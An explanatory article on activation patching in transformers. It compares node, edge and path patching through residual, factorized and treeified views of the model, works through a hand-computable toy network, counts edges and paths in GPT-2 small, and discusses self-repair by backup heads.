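# Node, edge and path patching: three causal interventions on transformers and how they differ

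## The transformer as a graph, drawn in three equivalent ways

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some intermediate values with those from a run on a different input, lets the computation finish, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means that the replaced part carries some of the information that distinguishes the two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that takes apart a trained network's computation to try to recover the algorithms it has learned. Researchers use patching mostly on transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models.

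The three common forms of activation patching differ in how much they replace. Node patching replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, edge patching replaces it for one chosen later component, and path patching replaces the input at the start of a whole route through the model. To show exactly what each form changes, a drawing of the transformer must show the changed part as a separate item. The usual drawing shows the components but not the individual connections between them, so edge patching and path patching need their own drawings.

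### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each component of the model then reads from these vectors and changes them only by adding its output to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream.

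There are two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which are small fully connected networks). An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position it computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons give a set of weights, which the head uses to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. The stream therefore enters a head in three roles, as query, key and value. An MLP applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

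Heads and MLPs are arranged in layers. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Much of the work on patching has used this model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes how an attention layer updates the stream. If the stream holds *x* when the layer begins, all 12 heads read *x*, the model adds their outputs together to get *y*, and the stream then holds *x* + *y*. The MLP reads this sum and adds its own output to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

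GPT-2 also rescales the stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) counts the rescaling before a head as part of that head. This keeps the rest of the drawing simple, because each component then receives a sum of earlier outputs, and all non-linear operations happen inside the components.

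### Two inputs and one measurement

Patching requires two inputs: a clean input, whose output the researcher wants to explain, and a corrupted input, which has the same form but lacks the information under study. The two runs then differ, as far as possible, only in that information. Papers also call these the reference and counterfactual inputs, or write them as x_orig and x_new.

The best-studied example is a task Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", since John is the giver. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They paired each sentence with one containing three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is intact and a name is still a sensible continuation,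 but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one person as the receiver.

Other papers corrupt the same task differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) swaps the two names, which makes John the right answer if they are swapped throughout the sentence. The choice of corruption affects how to interpret a result. Values from a prompt with three unrelated names carry no evidence for Mary or John, so patching them in should at most make the two equally likely. Values from a swapped prompt carry evidence for the wrong name, so patching them in can make that name more likely than the right one.

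To measure the effect, most work on this task uses the logit difference: the model's logit for the correct answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". A transformer turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, and the total cancels when one compares two tokens. The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

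logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name. The correct name scored higher than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, but its average probability was only 49 percent, which leaves about half for the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference does not reflect that other half, so it does not change when a component raises both names equally or raises the score of "the". This makes it convenient for studying how the model chooses between the two names, but the wrong measure for studying why it produces a name at all.

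### Storing activations, and the two directions

An activation is any intermediate value in a run, such as the output of one head at one token position. To patch activations, researchers usually first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component that might be of interest. They then run the model on the clean prompt, swap in a stored value at the chosen place, and compute everything after it from the altered value. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that introduces a patching library, describes the store as one large table with a row for each component that sends output anywhere. Each row holds one vector for every prompt and token position. The stored values from one corrupted run can be used for any number of patches.

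The procedure also works in reverse. One can run the model on the corrupted prompt and patch in stored values from the clean run to find out which ones restore the right answer.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different answers about whether it matters. Suppose that either of two heads could supply the name on its own. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one leaves the answer intact because the other still supplies the name. Corruption can therefore overlook a component that has a substitute. Wang and colleagues found such substitutes in GPT-2 small, where some heads take over copying names only when the heads that normally do it are disabled. If the answer instead needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so restoration can overlook a component that works only with another.

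### What value to patch in

The replacement need not come from a single other prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list four options that researchers have used:

- the activation from another input, such as the corrupted partner of the clean prompt;
- the mean activation over a set of inputs;
- zero;
- the activation from a run in which the researcher has added random noise to the token vectors.

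Zero is the simplest value to patch in, but Wang and colleagues abandoned it because it is arbitrary and produced noisy results in their experiments. Later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset, and removing that offset can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues instead patched in means, which remove what varies across a set of inputs and preserve what is constant, so the choice of set matters. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the fact that one of the names occurs twice, which the model can use. They also averaged within each template, since a given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

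An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much the result of patching can depend on the choice of replacement activation. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100 before the hyphen. The model continues with another number 88.1 percent of the time. When they patched head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6) with its activation from a noisy input, this share fell to 82.5 percent. When they used its activation from a prompt with a different number, the share stayed at 88.0 percent. Patching all heads together gave 26.9 percent with noise and 88.1 percent with another number. Noise removes information about both which number the prompt contains and whether it contains a number at all, while activations from a prompt with another number remove only the former. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it likely that head 5.6 helps to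 recognise that a number is there. If they are right, only the noise experiment could have revealed this.

Miller and colleagues give an example in which the true mechanism is known in advance. They use a model built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. At each position, the model computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to a second-layer head, carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so patching this connection with values from another input changes nothing, and a researcher would leave it out of the mechanism. Setting it to zero deletes the positions and breaks the computation, so a researcher would have to include it. Both answers are valid because they depend on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. That is the researcher's decision,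 but choosing a patch value makes it even if the researcher hasn't considered the question.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

GPT-2 small is too big to follow with pencil and paper, so from here on a toy network stands in for it. Its input is a single number *x*. It has three components: a head f0, an MLP f1 and a second head f2, with

f0(x) = 2x  f1(z) = z²  f2(z) = 2z

Each component reads the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. The output *Y* is the sum of the input and all three components' outputs. The clean input is *x* = 1 and the corrupted input is *x* = 2.

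| | Clean run: reads | Clean run: adds | Corrupted run: reads | Corrupted run: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | | 1 | | 2 |
| f0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| f1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 9 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 36 |
| f2 | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 | 24 | 2 + 4 + 36 = 42 | 84 |
| Output Y | | **36** | | **126** |

So the clean run gives 36 and the corrupted run gives 126. *Y* stands in for the logit difference. Patching corrupted values into the clean run moves the output away from 36, and replacing every value would make it 126.

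The toy model uses a single number in place of a set of long vectors and has no token positions. Its heads only double their input, whereas a real head is non-linear because its attention weights depend on its input. The square in f1 is the toy model's only non-linear step. Without it, the effects of different patches would add, and much of the difference between the three interventions would disappear.

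### The residual view

The usual drawing of a transformer shows the residual stream running from left to right. Each component takes a copy of the stream, computes an output from it, and adds that output back to the stream.

```
x ──┬────────+──┬────────+──┬────────+──> Y
    └─> f0 ──┘  └─> f1 ──┘  └─> f2 ──┘
```

In equations, with r₁ and r₂ for the state of the stream after f0 and after f1:

```
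r₁ = x  + f0(x)
r₂ = r₁ + f1(r₁)
Y  = r₂ + f2(r₂)
```

On the clean input, the stream holds 1, then 3, then 12, then 36. This is the residual view. Ordinary software also computes a transformer this way, because storing one running sum takes little memory.

In this drawing, we can separately change only the output of a whole component. If we replace the 2 that f0 adds, f1, f2 and *Y* all read a sum that contains the new number. We can't give f1 one version of f0's output and f2 another, because the 2 has already been added to the 1 to make 3 by the time either of them reads the stream.

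### The factorized view

The sum can be taken apart again. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, start from the rule that the stream after each step equals the stream before it plus the new output. Applying the rule repeatedly, they replace the stream by the list of things that went into it. Component number *i* then receives

y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ₋₁

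where y₀ is the embedded input and the other terms are the outputs of all earlier components. For the toy network, with each function's name also standing for its output, this gives

```
f0 reads  x
f1 reads  x + f0
f2 reads  x + f0 + f1
Y   =     x + f0 + f1 + f2
```

Each term on the right is now an edge, the contribution of one node's output to the input of one later node. In the factorized view, each edge is an arrow. A table shows the ten edges more clearly than crossing arrows would. Its rows are senders, its columns are receivers, and its entries are the values on the clean run.

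| From | to f0 | to f1 | to f2 | to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f0 | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| f1 | | | 9 | 9 |
| f2 | | | | 24 |
| Sum received | 1 | 3 | 12 | 36 |

The output of f0 appears three times in its row, once for each reader, and we can change any one of these entries without changing the other two. The column sums are the states of the stream in the residual view, and the computation is the same in both views.

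Some edges in this drawing span several layers, such as the one from *x* straight to *Y*, and the ordinary code has no separate connection for them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify these edges by the additivity of the stream. They argue that because components only add to the stream, an early output is still a term in the sum that a much later component reads. The running sum in the code is an efficient way to compute all these connections together. To keep the edges separate, software has to store the list of earlier outputs and add them up again for each component that reads them. Bhaskar and colleagues do this, and their implementation needs more GPU memory as a result.

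### The treeified view

In the factorized view, f0 still computes its output only once, so changing its input changes all three of its outgoing entries together. The treeified view removes this last piece of sharing.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define an operation, Treeify, that produces the tree. It takes a node whose output feeds more than one other node and makes a separate copy for each of them, along with everything upstream. It repeats this until every copy feeds exactly one node. In the toy network, f1 feeds f2 and *Y*, so it becomes two nodes, each with its own copies of f0 and *x*. The head f0 ends up with four copies, since it feeds *Y*, f2 and both copies of f1, and the input ends up with eight. The order of copying does not affect the final tree.

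```
Y ─┬─ x₁                         x → Y
   ├─ f0 ── x₂                   x → f0 → Y
   ├─ f1 ─┬─ x₃                  x → f1 → Y
   │      └─ f0 ── x₄            x → f0 → f1 → Y
   └─ f2 ─┬─ x₅                  x → f2 → Y
          ├─ f0 ── x₆            x → f0 → f2 → Y
          └─ f1 ─┬─ x₇           x → f1 → f2 → Y
                 └─ f0 ── x₈     x → f0 → f1 → f2 → Y
```

The right-hand column lists the paths. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output, and each copy of *x* stands at the start of exactly one. The same tree as an equation, with one numbered copy of *x* per path:

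Y = x₁ + f0(x₂) + f1(x₃ + f0(x₄)) + f2(x₅ + f0(x₆) + f1(x₇ + f0(x₈)))

This equation comes from expanding each function's argument in the factorized view until only *x* is left, then numbering the occurrences of *x*. Each of the eight occurrences can now take a different value. For example, setting x₄ to 2 and the others to 1 feeds the corrupted input only into the route through f0 and f1 to the output.

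If all eight copies are equal, the numbering makes no difference and the original network comes back. Putting in the definitions of the three functions gives

Y = x₁ + 2x₂ + (x₃ + 2x₄)² + 2 [ x₅ + 2x₆ + (x₇ + 2x₈)² ]

and with every copy equal to *x* this becomes 3x + 9x² + 2(3x + 9x²), or 9x + 27x². For *x* = 1 that is 36 and for *x* = 2 it is 18 + 108 = 126, the same outputs as before. The residual equations and the factorized ones reduce to the same formula, and they do so for every *x*, since each view comes from the one before by substituting equals for equals. Miller and colleagues likewise call the three formulations of a transformer equivalent. They are equivalent as long as nobody intervenes. What they differ in is the list of things that one can change separately: three outputs in the residual view of the toy network, ten connections in the factorized view, eight copies of the input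 in the treeified view.

A path is a route by which the input reaches the output. When several paths meet in a non-linear component, the result can't be divided into a separate share for each path, so the eight paths don't correspond to eight parts of the output that add up to 36. For example, the term (x₃ + 2x₄)² equals x₃² + 4x₃x₄ + 4x₄², and 4x₃x₄ depends on two paths at once.

### How many nodes, edges and paths

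The toy network has 3 internal nodes and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 edges, one for each filled cell in the table of the factorized view. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, since a path either passes through or skips each of the three components.

The same reasoning works for GPT-2 small, which has 12 × 12 = 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) also counts the input and the output as nodes, for a total of 158. Connecting every pair of nodes would give 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 edges. However, heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them adds to it, so none of them can feed another. Each layer has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of heads, which makes 792 pairs across the 12 layers. Subtracting these leaves 12,403 − 792 = 11,611 edges, the figure the paper reports.

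Many papers report more edges for the same model because they treat the query, key and value inputs of a head as three separate receivers. Each edge into a head then counts three times, while each edge into an MLP or the output still counts once. Computing the total therefore requires counting the edges into each type of node separately. If layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer *l* has 1 + 13*l* nodes before it: the input and the 13 components of each earlier layer. The MLP in layer *l* has those same nodes before it, plus the 12 heads in its own layer.

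| Edges leading into | One input per head | Query, key and value separate |
|---|---|---|
| the 144 heads | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| the 12 MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| the output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

Hanna and colleagues give the total as 32,491 edges, Conmy and colleagues round it to 32,000, and Elimadi was still using the same graph in September 2026. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) leaves out MLPs and counts 28,512 possible edges among the 144 heads. This is the product of 66 pairs of layers, 12 × 12 pairs of heads for each pair of layers, and three kinds of input.

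Paths multiply where edges add. On its way through one layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads or skip them, which makes 13 options, and can then go through the MLP or skip it, which makes 2. That gives 26 ways through a layer, and for 12 layers

26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

or roughly 10¹⁷ paths. This ignores token positions and counts each head once. With separate query, key and value inputs there are 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 options in place of 13, and the total rises to 74¹², about 2.7 × 10²². A machine that tested a million paths a second would need around 3,000 years for the smaller of the two numbers.

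If the number of heads per layer stays fixed, the number of components grows linearly with the number of layers, the number of edges roughly quadratically, and the number of paths exponentially. CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, has about 3.87 million edges by Bhaskar and colleagues' count, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small. A researcher with enough hardware can still examine every edge in a model that large, but no hardware can examine every path even in GPT-2 small, so anyone who uses the treeified view has to choose a few paths or groups of paths to examine.

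### The graph is a choice

All these counts assume that the nodes are heads and MLPs, but the model can be divided in other ways. A coarse graph might use whole layers as nodes, and a fine one might use single neurons. The division must be faithful to the computation, but many different divisions are. Conmy and colleagues describe choosing one as a separate step of the research, after choosing the task and before any patching.

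Rewriting a node as several nodes whose outputs add up to the original's output turns one graph into another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the common cases. An attention layer splits into its heads, because its output is the sum of theirs. The list of vectors at the different token positions splits into one piece per position. A single vector splits into its projection onto some subspace (a chosen set of directions) and the remainder, so one can patch the part that might encode, say, a name and keep the rest. An activation can also be split into its mean and its deviation from the mean. The mean is the same for every input, so patching in its value from another input changes nothing, and the deviation carries all the differences between inputs.

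In the toy network, we can replace f2(z) = 2z with two parallel heads that each return *z*. Their outputs add up to 2*z*, so the network still gives 36 and 126, but it now has 4 internal nodes, 14 edges and 12 paths instead of 3, 10 and 8. Six of the edges lead into the two new heads, so we can now change the input to one head without changing the input to the other, which was not possible in the original graph.

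On a real model, the rewrite by token position usually matters most. In the prompt about Mary and John, the work a head does at the second "John" may differ from the work it does at the final "to", but a graph without positions represents both with a single node. A graph with positions has a separate node for every component at every position, and a head's node connects to nodes at its own position and at later ones. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that, for prompts of the indirect object task in which the names come in the order Mary, John, John, this graph has on average about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small, some 18 times the 32,491 of the graph without positions. Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million. The size of the graph also depends on the length of the prompt.

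Nodes can also be smaller than a head. Bhaskar and colleagues follow a convention that splits each head into four nodes, for query, key, value and output. Miller and colleagues mention studies whose nodes are neurons, subspaces or sparse features. Sparse features are directions that a separate learning procedure extracts from the activations in the hope that each stands for one recognisable thing.

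Software libraries add smaller differences in edge counts. Miller and colleagues found that their patching library and the one published by Conmy and colleagues count different numbers of edges on equivalent graphs, because one lists some internal connections that the other leaves implicit. They therefore had to compare proportions of edges instead of numbers. Proportions are no more reliable when the graphs themselves differ. For example, 1,000 edges are 3.1 percent of GPT-2 small if query, key and value are separate and 8.6 percent if they are not.

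## Node patching: changing a component's output for everything that reads it

Node patching uses the residual view, in which the smallest thing one can change is a component's whole output. The researcher saves a node's output from a corrupted run, then adds it to the residual stream in a clean run in place of the node's own output. All later components then read the altered stream. The node effect is the metric's value in this patched run minus its value in an unpatched clean run.

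Components that run before the node, or in parallel with it in the same layer, keep their clean values because they don't read its output. Later components are recomputed, so the measured change includes both the patch's direct effect and the effects of their responses to it.

In the toy network, the clean output is 36. To patch f0, we replace its clean output, 2, with its corrupted output, 4. Then f1 reads 1 + 4 = 5 and adds 25, f2 reads 1 + 4 + 25 = 30 and adds 60, and the network's output is 1 + 4 + 25 + 60 = 90. To patch f1, we leave f0 at 2 and replace f1's clean output, 9, with its corrupted output, 36. Then f2 reads 39 and adds 78, and the network's output is 117. The table also gives the results for f2 and for the reverse procedure, which patches clean values into the corrupted run.

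| Node | Corrupted value in clean run: Y | Change from 36 | Clean value in corrupted run: Y | Change from 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 90 | +54 | 60 | −66 |
| f1 | 117 | +81 | 45 | −81 |
| f2 | 96 | +60 | 66 | −60 |

The three effects in the clean run add up to 195, although replacing everything moves the output by only 90. The effects overlap because the 36 we patch into f1 is what f1 computes when both *x* and f0 are corrupted, so it already includes f0's effect through f1. A node effect is therefore not a share of the total, and several nodes can each account for most of the same behavior.

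### Node effects as indirect effects

Let M(x) be the value of the node on input *x*, and let Y(x, m) be the output when the model runs on *x* but the node has the value *m*. The node effect is

Y(x_clean, M(x_corrupted)) − Y(x_clean, M(x_clean))

where the second term is just the ordinary clean output. Researchers usually average this difference over many pairs of prompts.

Statisticians call this quantity the natural indirect effect. It comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the change in health if patients took the extra aspirin but not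 the drug. Its direct effect is the change if they took the drug but no extra aspirin. Unlike a doctor, who can't observe the same patient under both conditions, a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt as often as necessary.

With f0 as the mediator in the toy network, the indirect effect is the 54 from the table. For the direct effect, we change the input to 2 and hold f0 at its clean value of 2, which gives an output of 60, or 24 more than the clean run. The two effects sum to 78, but the total effect is 90. The remaining 12 comes from an interaction. Because f1 squares the sum of *x* and f0, changing both at once raises the output by more than the two separate changes combined.

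Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this interaction is also the difference between the two directions of patching, which is 66 − 54 = 12 for f0. The interaction depends on how much the node's value changes, how much everything that bypasses the node changes, and how strongly the rest of the model curves. After f0, the toy network computes 3r₁ + 3r₁², which has second derivative 6, where r₁ is the state of the stream. The node's value changes by 2 and the input that bypasses it changes by 1, so the interaction is 2 × 1 × 6 = 12. Only linear steps follow f1 and f2, so their effects have the same size in both directions.

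Real models are far from linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effects on the indirect object task, once by restoring activations and once by corrupting them. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.919, where 1 would mean the same order. With three unrelated names, it was only 0.509. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. The ranking of heads can therefore change greatly with the direction of patching, even when the model and prompts stay the same.

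### Three early forms

Vig and colleagues used node patching to study gender bias in GPT-2 models. In one example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 percent of the time and "she" 22.4 percent. With "man" instead of "nurse", the figures are 31.5 and 2.4 percent. To find out which neurons carry this difference, the researchers left "nurse" in the prompt but gave neurons at that word's position the values they take for "man".

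For attention heads, they used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he" to get the second input. They replaced a head's attention weights, not its output, so the head still read the clean vectors but mixed them in the proportions it would use for the other sentence. In GPT-2 small, replacing the weights of 10 heads had as much effect as replacing those of all 144.

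They also found that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the small interaction between heads and the rest of the model to the choice of prompts. Swapping one pronoun changes the activations only slightly, and a non-linear function is approximately linear over a small change.

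Also in 2020, Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied interchange interventions to the language model BERT on a lexical entailment task, such as judging that any dog is also an animal. According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in this method the researcher also assigns the node a meaning in advance, for example that it carries information about entailment, and uses this meaning to predict how the output should change. This is a stricter test than checking only whether the output changes.

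Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts, such as the Colosseum being in Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as a method that needs only one prompt. The researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, then patches clean activations back in to see which ones restore the answer. The result is sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can produce the right answer without any patch. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it whenever they patch clean values into a corrupted run.

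Neurons, attention weights and MLP layers are each nodes in some graph of the model. In all three methods, the new value reaches everything that reads the node, so none can isolate a path.

### Direct effects and effects through another component

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same under node patching. In one, component A affects the output C only through component B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens A's signal. In both, patching either A or B changes the output.

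In a variant of the toy network, the effect of A is exactly equal in the two cases. Only f1 can read f0 in this variant, and it passes on a copy of f0's output along with the square it computes. The output of f0 can therefore reach f2 and *Y* only through f1.

| | Original network | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of f0 | f1, f2 and Y | f1 only |
| f1 adds | (x + f0)² | (x + f0)² + f0 |
| Clean output | 36 | 36 |
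| Corrupted output | 126 | 126 |
| Output with f0 patched | 90 | 90 |

With f0 patched in the variant, f1 adds 25 + 4 = 29, f2 reads 1 + 29 = 30 and adds 60, and the output is 1 + 29 + 60 = 90. The output changes by 54, as before, although f0 now has one reader instead of three. Patching f1 does distinguish the networks, giving 117 in the original and 123 in the variant. But a researcher has only one of these networks to study, and neither number on its own shows how f0 reaches the output.

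Wang and colleagues faced this problem in GPT-2 small. Heads called name movers write the answer by attending to a name earlier in the sentence and copying it to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Patching either group as nodes can change the logit difference, even though only the name movers write the name. Wang and colleagues devised their own form of path patching to separate a head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads.

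### The same heads with two different replacements

On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, with noise and with another number as replacements. They measured the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They also computed the divergence over numerical continuations only.

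| Patched | Replacement from | KL, all continuations | KL, numbers only | Chance of a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 5.6 | noisy input | 0.025 | 0.006 | 82.5% |
| Head 5.6 | another number | 0.011 | 0.008 | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | noisy input | 0.017 | 0.004 | 83.9% |
| Head 6.1 | another number | 0.003 | 0.002 | 88.3% |
| All heads | noisy input | 2.328 | 0.883 | 26.9% |
| All heads | another number | 3.108 | 3.393 | 88.1% |

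Replacing head 6.1's activations with noise lowers the chance that the model predicts a number from 88.1 to 83.9 percent, but hardly changes which numbers it prefers. Replacing them with activations from a prompt containing another number has almost no effect on either. A researcher would therefore include head 6.1 in an account of how the model handles these prompts only if they used noise. The result for head 5.6 is less clear, because activations from another number change the preferences among numbers slightly more than noise does. The head may therefore also carry a little information about which number the prompt contains.

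Noise implicated more heads across the whole model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest this is partly because noise produces activations the model has never encountered, which can disrupt later components that have no role in the task. They say one can't decide which of the two maps of heads is closer to the true mechanism without knowing that mechanism.

### Compensation by other components

Components after the node are recomputed after the patch, so they can make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads normally write the answer, because other heads now wrote the name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effect in the damaged model and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four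 of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the other four copied both names or mainly the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

A node effect is therefore the loss of the node's own contribution minus whatever later components make up. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study that named this self-repair the Hydra effect and found that later components made up about 70 percent of the loss. They conclude that an important component usually remains visible, because even 30 percent of a large effect is fairly large. But the visible part can be much smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting head 9.9 in a clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth, while restoring it in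 a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, which ranks it first.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested whether the backup heads cause the recovery. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their intact-model outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response to the removal was supporting the answer.

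They also prove that no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can reliably find such backups, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and zero effect as a component that never matters. They instead measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Given a randomly chosen backup head and a randomly chosen other head, this ranking places the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. However, the researcher must already know the main heads to use this method.

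Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight backup heads don't all behave alike. The effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, as expected of a backup. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect either way. Head 9.0 could not have responded, since it is in layer 9 and therefore reads none of the name movers. Head 10.7, which normally works against the correct name, also changes. Corrupting it raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. Some of the recovery may therefore come from heads that stop working against the correct name, rather than from heads that start to promote it.

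Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally doesn't involve a component switching on. On their account, some later components always counteract a signal in proportion to its strength, so when the signal disappears, their opposition disappears too. Suppose that a head adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later component subtracts 0.7 times that amount. The score is 3 with the head and 0 without it. If the later component is instead a true backup, which adds nothing while the head works and 7 when it is gone, the score is 10 with the head and 7 without it. The node effect is −3 in both cases. It accurately measures the head's net contribution in the first case, but in the second it understates what the head does in the intact model, because the 7 comes from a component that is inactive there.

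To distinguish the two, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a standing counterweight should change linearly from the start. They tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other small components, 68 had a response with a reliable slope, and 52 of these moved against the signal while 16 moved with it. They also fitted lines to three signal strengths, which predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. But they had picked these components for their link to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and they acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit too. In the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line,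 all as counterweights. The account doesn't cover the other three.

The recovery Gong and colleagues measured is compatible with either account, because the backup heads' response grew gradually as more name movers were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in one model, Pythia-410M. As the first ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) were removed one by one, the backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so. A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads among them barely responded, so their response to the full removal must depend on changes that reach them by other routes.

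## Edge patching: changing what one component receives from another

Edge patching uses the factorized view, where each reader has its own list of earlier outputs. The researcher picks a sender and a reader, then replaces the sender's entry in that reader's list with the sender's output from the corrupted run. All other readers still receive the sender's current output. The edge effect is the resulting change in the metric.

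Edge patching distinguishes the two toy networks from the previous section, which both gave 90 when we patched f0 as a node. In the variant, f1 is the only reader of f0, so patching the edge f0→f1 also gives 90. In the original network it gives 84, because f0 has two other readers.

### What the reader receives

Let z_u be the output that node *u* computes in the current run, and z′_u its stored output from the corrupted run. A reader *v* normally receives the sum of z_u over all earlier nodes. To patch the edge from a sender *s*, we add the difference between the sender's two values:

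input to v = Σ z_u + (z′_s − z_s)

The reader computes its output from this altered sum, and everything after it runs as usual. The edge effect therefore includes later components' responses to the change in the reader's output, but not any effect the sender has on the network's output through other routes.

When we patch f0→f1 in the toy network, f1 reads 5 and adds 25, as it did when we patched f0 as a node. But the other readers still receive 2 from f0, so f2 reads 1 + 2 + 25 = 28 and adds 56, and the output is 1 + 2 + 25 + 56 = 84. If we patch f0→f2 instead, f1 still adds 9, f2 reads 14 and adds 28, and the output is 40. Patching f0→Y gives 38. The table shows the effects of all ten edges as changes from the unpatched output of 36.

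| From | to f0 | to f1 | to f2 | to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +54 | +21 | +2 | +1 |
| f0 | | +48 | +4 | +2 |
| f1 | | | +54 | +27 |
| f2 | | | | +60 |

Nearly all of f0's influence passes through f1. The effects of its three edges add up to its node effect of 54 because only one of those edges leads to the non-linear component.

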